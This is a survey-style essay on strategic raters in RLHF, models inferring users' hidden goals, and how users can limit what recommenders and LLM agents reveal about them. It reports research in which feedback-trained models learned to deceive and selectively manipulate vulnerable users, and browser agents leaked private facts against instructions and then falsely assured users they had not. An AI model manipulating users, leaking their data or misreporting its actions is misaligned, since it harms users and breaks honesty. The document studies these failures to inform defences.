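The number α sets how fast inaccurate raters lose influence. Under squared error, a rater who wants to keep her weight does best to report what she actually believes. Suppose she believes that customers will prefer answer A with probability 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 · 0.3² + 0.3 · 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, it is 0.30.

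Hao and Duan prove that their system's total error over T rounds exceeds the best single rater's by an amount that grows no faster than √T. With a plain average or a median, the gap can grow in proportion to T. They also state that the median is not truthful, which seems to conflict with Moulin's result. The results differ because each rater in their model wants the system to pick her own report and doesn't care about the outcome, so under the median rule everyone tries to report the same number as everyone else.

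The method is of limited use for inferring hidden goals because it identifies the people who best predict what customers like, and learns what they expect customers to like but not what they want themselves. It also doesn't account for a rater who answers ordinary questions accurately to increase the weight given to her answers, then uses that weight to sway the one question she cares about. The simulations used randomly generated preferences, so they do not show how people would respond.

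*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies the idea to questions with a factual answer, such as whether a road is congested. The platform can later check these answers against road sensors, but sensors can't check how formal an answer should be. The new version also covers the case where only one person answers in each round, and it tolerates some error in the checks.

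### Do real raters steer?

There is very little direct evidence that people who rate language models answer strategically. The papers that assume they do mostly cite examples from other settings. Hao and Duan mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, and their later paper adds online workers who lie on screening questions to qualify for better-paid tasks, not to change a model. The review on social choice states that annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers, but it bases this claim on a mathematical result about incentives.

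Paid raters may have little reason to steer a model. Each is one of many, few are likely to know how the developer combines their answers, and they may never use the finished model. Chat users have more at stake. In the music-player experiment, which did not involve a language model, people changed their behaviour when they learned how an algorithm used their ratings. Some chat users may do the same with a thumbs-up button.

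Other studies show that raters' answers are often unfaithful for reasons unrelated to strategy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion on the spot or have none. They found that raters in two RLHF datasets contradicted themselves systematically. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful.

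In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped some of the preferences that people had just given, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Someone who doesn't notice that her choice has changed is probably not following a careful plan. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Halving the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, which suggests that a few careless raters do limited harm. However, scores on the standard accuracy test hardly changed even then, so a developer who relied on it could also miss steering.

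Raters' beliefs about a system also affect their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Their preferences changed when the researchers changed their beliefs about what the car could do. A rater who prefers the cautious manoeuvre because she doubts the car's abilities is not trying to steer the learner, but a strategy-aware learner would still have to know her belief to interpret her choice.

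A strategy-aware learner for RLHF would therefore have to account for raters with no settled preference, as well as the faithful raters that the mixture learner in the word search could recognise.

### Can a model work out why a user wrote a prompt?

Chat users can also steer with the prompt itself. For example, a user might ask for comments on her own essay but say that a colleague wrote it, expecting harsher criticism that way. The statement is false, but it is good evidence that she wants frank criticism. A naive model would treat the statement as true and might suggest tactful ways to pass on the comments. A strategy-aware model would account for the reasons someone might say this and concentrate on the essay's faults.

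The closest tests of whether models can infer a user's hidden goal ask about people in described situations, rather than using prompts that people wrote to steer the model. *MotiveBench* (2025) presents a character and asks what she will do next and why. In one question, the model must infer that a woman with strong ties to her community would organise a concert to raise money for local causes. Small models often gave superficial answers. Large models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which newer models have since replaced, did best.

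*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared motive ratings from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models with ratings from 867 people who read versions of the same scenario. The ratings covered four motives, including concern for others and competition. The models gave too much weight to good motives and too little to bad ones. If this tendency carries over to real prompts, a model may be slow to recognise that a user is misleading it, but the study did not test that.

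Reading a described scenario is also easier in one respect, because the description gives the model facts about the character, while a chat user reveals only what she chooses to write. With a chat user, the model must also guess what she believes about the model, as with the TikTok users who watched beard-cutting videos to be shown more sport. The user with the essay expects models to flatter authors, and her false statement makes little sense without that belief.

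*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) is a related benchmark in which the language model, rather than the user, has something to gain. It put eight models in the position of the customer in Crawford and Sobel's game, with a known bias towards a higher number than the receiver wants. Without a hint, the models reported the true value plus their bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. When the researchers told them how many different messages an equilibrium would contain, the reasoning models worked out the correct ranges, and the strongest used them in 84 to 99% of its messages. Calculating a strategic message with a hint is a different task from recognising one in a user's prompt.

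### When the model influences the feedback

A model that learns from feedback can also affect the feedback it gets. Suppose a developer rewards a chat model for each thumbs-up. The model can get more thumbs-ups by helping users reach their goals, but also by flattering users or misleading them about how well it has done. Training reinforces any of these behaviors that users approve of.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studies language models trained on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

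A hypothetical example shows why training can favour such targeting. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation, and that 80% of users approve of an ordinary helpful answer. A manipulative answer wins approval from 95% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the rest. A model that manipulated everyone would have an approval rate of 21.5%, so training would discourage that. If it manipulated only the vulnerable users, its approval rate would rise from 80% to 80.3%. Training would favour this change, but a developer who checked only the average would hardly notice it.

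The experiment used simulated users, so it shows what training can produce, not how often this happens in commercial products. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary RLHF, where training on raters' comparisons of the model's answers can amplify biases in those answers.

To target vulnerable users, a model has to infer what kind of person is writing and predict how she will respond. A strategy-aware learner needs much the same skill to infer a hidden goal, so a better model of the user could make a system more helpful or more manipulative, depending on what its training rewards. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is rewarded for achieving what the human actually wants, and misleading her does not by itself increase that reward. Training on user feedback rewards the model for the feedback itself, so misleading the user can increase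 its reward.

The user's goal may also change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender trained for long-term results has an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A service that has taught a viewer to like low-quality, repetitive videos could then infer her new goal correctly and serve it well. Her feedback would accurately reflect that goal, so neither a naive nor a strategy-aware learner would detect a problem.

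Carroll and colleagues recommend that designers predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before they deploy it. Designers then compare the predicted change with one they consider safe, such as how preferences would develop without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders that stayed close to the safe change avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged. Designers still have to decide which changes are acceptable, and they cannot rely on clicks to decide, because users whose tastes have changed will click on what they now like.

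## How much does a user give away, and can she limit it?

Behaviour that reveals a user's goal to a system she trusts also reveals it to anyone else who sees the behaviour and can interpret it equally well. That could be an advertiser who buys the data or a relative who shares her account. The keen subscriber wanted to hide her goal from the seller, but often a user wants the system's help and wants to limit only what others learn.

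### The price of help in bits

Suppose a system has to guess which of two equally likely goals a user has, and it asks her one yes/no question. If she always answers truthfully, the system is always right and she leaks one bit. She can leak less by answering falsely at random some of the time. These false answers are not steering, because she does not give them to change what the system does next.

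| Probability of a false answer | How often the system is right | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.11 | 89% | 0.50 bits |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 bits |

In the last row, her answer does not depend on her goal, so it reveals nothing about it. The system can therefore only guess her goal and cannot tailor its help to her.

The user has to reveal little about her goal to get the first improvements in help. Raising the system's accuracy from 50% to 75% requires 0.19 bits, and raising it from 75% to 100% requires another 0.81. But the small number of bits can be misleading, because an observer who sees the same answer is also right 75% of the time.

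In surveys on sensitive subjects, social scientists use a technique called randomised response, in which people give false answers at random. *Topology of Privacy* (Erdmann, 2017) includes it in a short history of privacy research. No single answer reveals much, but researchers can still estimate the true share of "yes" answers from the total. If everyone answers falsely with probability 0.25 and 40% say "yes", the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5, or 30%.

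This method works even against an observer who knows that a quarter of her answers are false, because one answer changes the observer's odds by at most a factor of three. The protection weakens if she answers the same question repeatedly and decides anew each time whether to lie. After three answers, the majority answer is true 84% of the time and she has leaked 0.45 bits. After eleven, it is true 97% of the time. She could avoid this by deciding once and repeating that answer, but a film service learns about her taste from many different choices, and she would have to falsify all of them consistently.

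Halkidi and Koutsopoulos (2020), in *Recommender systems with selfish users*, propose that software on the user's side should blend her true ratings with a neutral profile:

declared rating = (1 − δ) · neutral rating + δ · true rating

The software blends her true ratings with a neutral profile, staying as close to neutral as it can while keeping her recommendations within a set distance of those her true ratings would produce. For example, if the neutral rating is 3, her true rating for a film is 5, and the blending weight δ is 0.5, the software submits 4. Users who submit nothing get very poor recommendations or none, so blending looks like a good compromise.

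But blending follows a fixed rule, so an observer who expects it can reverse it. If the observer knows the neutral rating and δ, they can calculate that the true rating was 5. Without δ, they can still tell that the true rating was above the neutral one. The declared profile also contains the same films as the true one, so blending does not hide what the user has watched.

### Routes that fit more than one goal

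A user can choose actions that would make sense for several goals instead of giving false answers. Researchers have studied this mostly with routes on a map. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) imagine a convoy taking an important person to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin. They distinguish "simulation" (suggesting a false goal) from "dissimulation" (hiding the real one).

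Their observer considers all destinations equally likely at first and then favours the one towards which the traveller has made the most progress. Suppose a woman wants to walk to a clinic six blocks north and four blocks east without revealing where she is going. A library is six blocks north and four blocks west. If she walks north for six blocks before turning east, she makes equal progress towards both buildings until she turns. Masters and Sardina give a formula for the distance from the real goal at which hiding has to stop:

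distance = (c + a − b)/2

Here a is the distance from the start to the real goal, b is the distance from the start to the false goal, and c is the distance between the two goals. In the example this is (8 + 10 − 10)/2, or four blocks, and she turns four blocks from the clinic. No route to the clinic is shorter than her ten-block walk, so she hides her goal for six blocks without walking any farther.

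She could also walk to the library first and then to the clinic, which would take 18 blocks. The automated observer uses only her current position, so this route would deceive it until she was four blocks from the clinic. A human observer would notice that she had passed the library without stopping. If there were no other possible destinations, he would know her goal while she was still eight blocks away.

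A user who hides her goal usually reaches it less efficiently. Masters and Sardina tested 50 problems on maps from computer games. The shortest routes to the goal had an average length of 215.9, and routes through a false goal averaged 375.2, which is 74% longer. The shortest routes that kept the real goal from looking most likely until the last possible point averaged 248.7, or 15% longer than the shortest routes overall.

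### When the observer expects concealment

Masters and Sardina assume the observer does not expect deception. An observer who expects it will consider who would choose such a route. Suppose people are equally likely to be going to the clinic or the library, and everyone going to the clinic takes the middle street, but only one in five people going to the library does. The odds that a person on the middle street is going to the clinic are 5 to 1, and anyone on another street must be going to the library. Averaged over both cases, the choice of street reveals 0.61 bits about the destination.

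Visible concealment is informative when people with one goal use it more often than people with another. If everyone going to the library also took the middle street, an observer would learn nothing about their destination until they turned. The woman's privacy therefore depends on how people with nothing to hide behave.

The observer may also be able to intervene. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) points out that earlier methods assume an observer who only watches. If an observer closed the middle street after three blocks, the woman would have to turn early or take a detour. A recommender can do something similar by choosing which films to ask about.

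An observer who watches the same person repeatedly can learn her habits. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated travellers on grids with five possible goals. The observer, a neural network trained on ordinary routes, guessed the goal after seeing the first 40 to 60% of each route. It was then given the true goal and updated before the next trip. Each test had 400 trips.

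One traveller used the method of *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), which chooses actions that keep several goals plausible. It deceived the observer well at first, but its routes hardly varied and the observer soon learned to recognise them. A second traveller adjusted its behaviour after every trip, but only in response to what the observer had already learned, and its deception also became less effective. Cao and colleagues' method, which also accounts for how the observer learns, kept changing its routes and hid the goal best throughout, although its routes were slightly longer.

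After each trip in the test, the traveller learned how likely the observer had considered each goal, an advantage that few users have. Even so, when the researchers added pirates who used the observer's guesses to chase the traveller, captures increased with every method as the observer gained experience, though more slowly with the new method.

### Putting off the revealing action

A user who can't hide her goal permanently may still be able to delay its discovery. In an example by Erdmann, Claire is one of five authors of travel guides, and an observer who knows who wrote each book wants to identify her. She worked on the guides to Berlin, Caen and Dublin. No other author worked on both Berlin and Dublin, so mentioning those two identifies her, and the observer can then infer that she also worked on Caen. If she mentions Caen first or second, the observer needs all three books to identify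 her.

Erdmann generally advises revealing first what an observer could infer anyway. A viewer who follows this advice would start with choices that fit many goals and leave the distinctive ones until later.

But the order itself can give her away. Suppose Claire always starts with Caen, while that guide's two other authors always start with a different book. An observer who knows these habits can identify her after one book. Erdmann therefore recommends choosing at random among the orders that delay identification. He also notes that if the observer sees each action as it happens, a person may have to keep acting after reaching the goal. A viewer, for example, might have to keep browsing after finding the film she wanted.

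Delaying when her goal becomes clear protects the user only if the observer has to act before she finishes, as an assassin waiting for a convoy does. It helps little against a company that keeps its records for years. It also delays the system's help, because the system cannot identify her goal any earlier than an equally capable observer can.

### Separate accounts and private modes

A user can also try to keep any one observer from seeing all her behaviour. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), a paper on planning for several observers, notes that research on hiding a robot's goal commonly assumes that the observer knows the robot's entire path. A viewer with two accounts can keep one interest separate from the rest. Each account can still get useful recommendations for the interests it covers, but a new account has no history, so its first recommendations will be poor.

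Separating accounts fails if an observer can link them. In 2006, Netflix published anonymised records for a competition, and researchers identified some viewers by comparing the records with public data. Erdmann reports that eight film ratings with their dates were generally enough to single out 99% of the viewers in the data, even when some of the ratings and dates were wrong. A second account under a different name therefore gives little protection if its owner rates the same films on both accounts at about the same time.

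A private mode may prevent the platform from recording her behaviour, if it works as promised, but she gives up recommendations based on what she does there. An observer who can see only that the mode is on may still learn something about the subject of her session. Suppose that 5% of all sessions concern a sensitive subject, and that people use private mode in 60% of those sessions and in 10% of the others. Seeing that the mode is on then raises the probability that a session is sensitive from 5% to 24%. If she used private mode for everything, turning it on would reveal nothing about the subject.

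### What an agent's choices reveal

When a software agent acts for a user, its choices can reveal her goals and other private facts to the people and websites it deals with. Two papers from September 2026 measured this leakage.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied assistants that remember their users' preferences. Their "user model" is the assistant's stored profile of the user, not an assumption about how she chooses her input. An outsider, such as a service provider, tried to infer this profile by sending the assistant ordinary requests, without seeing its memory or asking about it. For example, if an assistant repeatedly chooses vegetarian food when nobody has mentioned a diet, the outsider can infer that the user is probably vegetarian.

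The researchers' program made such inferences from up to 17 requests per user. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of its claims that were correct with the share of the true facts it found, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across four sets of tasks and three memory systems, it scored 0.619, while the best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100. Most of the information came from comparing several choices. In a smaller test, the program scored 0.651 with all its evidence and 0.003 with only the text of the first answer.

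A later test covered memory services from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0, with three requests per user. The average score was 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best earlier method. Half of the program's claims were correct, and it found half of the facts.

The results show that this kind of inference is possible, but they do not measure how much real users leak. The conversation histories were synthetic, and the test of the commercial services covered only 20 facts per service. The researchers checked beforehand that each service had stored the facts, so the score does not include facts that a service would not have stored.

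Private facts also leak when agents use websites on people's behalf. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as browser agents. In each session, the agent first read a private fact about the user on one website and then did a task on another. The second website offered several specific options, one of which matched the fact, and a general option that completed the task equally well. The user had told the agent not to reveal her other accounts or personal details to any website.

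In one scenario, the agent learned that the user belonged to a trade union and then registered her for a community event, either through the union or without naming an organisation. Agents that had read about her membership chose the union in 90.3% of sessions, which revealed her membership to the event's website.

Agents that had read a private fact leaked it in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions by choosing the specific option that matched it. The researchers varied the fact and the order of the options to check that agents were not just choosing options they liked. Agents chose a given specific option 1.2% of the time when they had read a different fact. When they had read no private fact, they chose the general option in 87.2% of sessions.

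Recognising that a fact was private did little to stop agents from leaking it. In 1,383 of the 7,630 sessions, the agent wrote in its memory that it would not share what it had learned, but it still leaked the fact in 784 of those sessions (56.7%). Some agents seem to have understood the instruction as a ban on stating the fact, and did not consider what their choice would reveal. One opened a guide for customers on the user's subscription plan, then assured her that it had not shared the plan's name. Agents gave such false assurances in 34.5% of the sessions with a leak.

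Leakage depended on the kind of fact. Shahriar and colleagues measured it as how much more often agents that had read a fact made choices matching it than agents that had not. The increase averaged 83 percentage points for personal attributes, account settings and links to particular items, such as documents the user owned, but was only 2.6 points for the name of the user's bank. The websites were simple and artificial, and the agents kept their full history throughout each session, so the rates may differ on real websites or with agents that forget more.

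The two studies involve different trade-offs. A caterer can't provide vegetarian food without learning that someone wants it, so the user has to reveal the preference to get help. In the AgentTell tasks, the general option would have been enough, so the agents revealed private facts unnecessarily.

### Can a defence keep the help and stop the leak?

Li, Xiao and colleagues tested three defences, two of which checked each answer before the assistant gave it. One checked whether the information was appropriate to share, and the other checked what the recipient could do with it. After 16 further requests, the program's scores were still about 65% and 90% of what they had been without a defence. An answer that reveals little by itself can still add to what an outsider has learned from earlier ones.

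The third defence compared the assistant's choice with the one it would have made without knowing anything about the user. It withheld choices once the accumulated differences revealed too much. This reduced the program's average score to 0.187, compared with about 0.32 and 0.44 for the other two defences. Most of the benefit came from the comparison, since the defence worked almost as well without tracking earlier requests.

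But the assistant also became less useful. The researchers tried several levels of strictness, and none both stopped the leakage and kept the assistant as helpful as it was without a defence. This is the same trade-off as with the yes/no answer. The help depends on the assistant choosing differently for different users, and an observer learns from those differences.

### Limits on the system's side

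A user can control only her own behaviour, but a system can also limit what it does with the goals it infers. It can restrict the purposes it uses them for, as the film service does when it uses clicks to choose films but not to set prices. The platform that promised to ignore mainstream viewing went further by excluding some data altogether. An agent could also keep information from one task out of unrelated ones. If the agent in the union example had used the membership only to answer the user's question about it, it would have revealed nothing to the event's website.

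Such a limit may work better if the agent does not retain the fact. Agents recorded the private fact in memory in 93.3% of sessions when the first task required it, and in 25.5% when it did not. Once they had recorded it, they leaked it more than 80% of the time, whether or not the task had required it. Shahriar and colleagues recommend two safeguards, which they did not test. Agents would carry over only what the next task needs, since clearing the memory completely could make legitimate tasks impossible. They would also consider what a choice would reveal before making it, and prefer the general option when it is enough for the task.

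To forget a user's goal, a system has to delete its conclusion about the goal as well as the answers that led to it. Li, Xiao and colleagues cite a test in which storing summaries instead of full conversations reduced the recovery of planted secret text by 64 to 76%. But their own results show that an outsider can still infer a fact if the summary affects the assistant's choices.

Restrictions on access have a similar gap. The outsider in the experiments had no access to the user's account or stored data, so protecting the database would not have helped. The system would also have to restrict who can observe choices based on her profile. For example, it could use her dietary preference when dealing with a caterer she has chosen, but ignore her profile when a stranger asks for a restaurant recommendation. The stranger would then learn nothing about her from the answer, though the recommendation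 might not suit her.

Finally, the system can ask the user before acting on an inferred goal. Suppose correct help is worth 1 to her, wrong help is worth −3, and answering a question is worth −0.2. If the system is right with probability q, acting immediately is worth q − 3(1 − q), or 4q − 3, on average. Asking first is worth 0.8 if she answers truthfully, so the system should ask unless q is above 0.95. For the user who answers falsely a quarter of the time, acting immediately would be worth 0 on average.

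Asking also lets her refuse help that would reveal her goal to others. But if the system asks on a shared screen whether she would like to see more films about divorce, anyone watching learns what it suspects, even if she doesn't answer. The system could avoid this by asking every user the same question with the same options, whatever it has inferred, though this would take a little of everyone's time.
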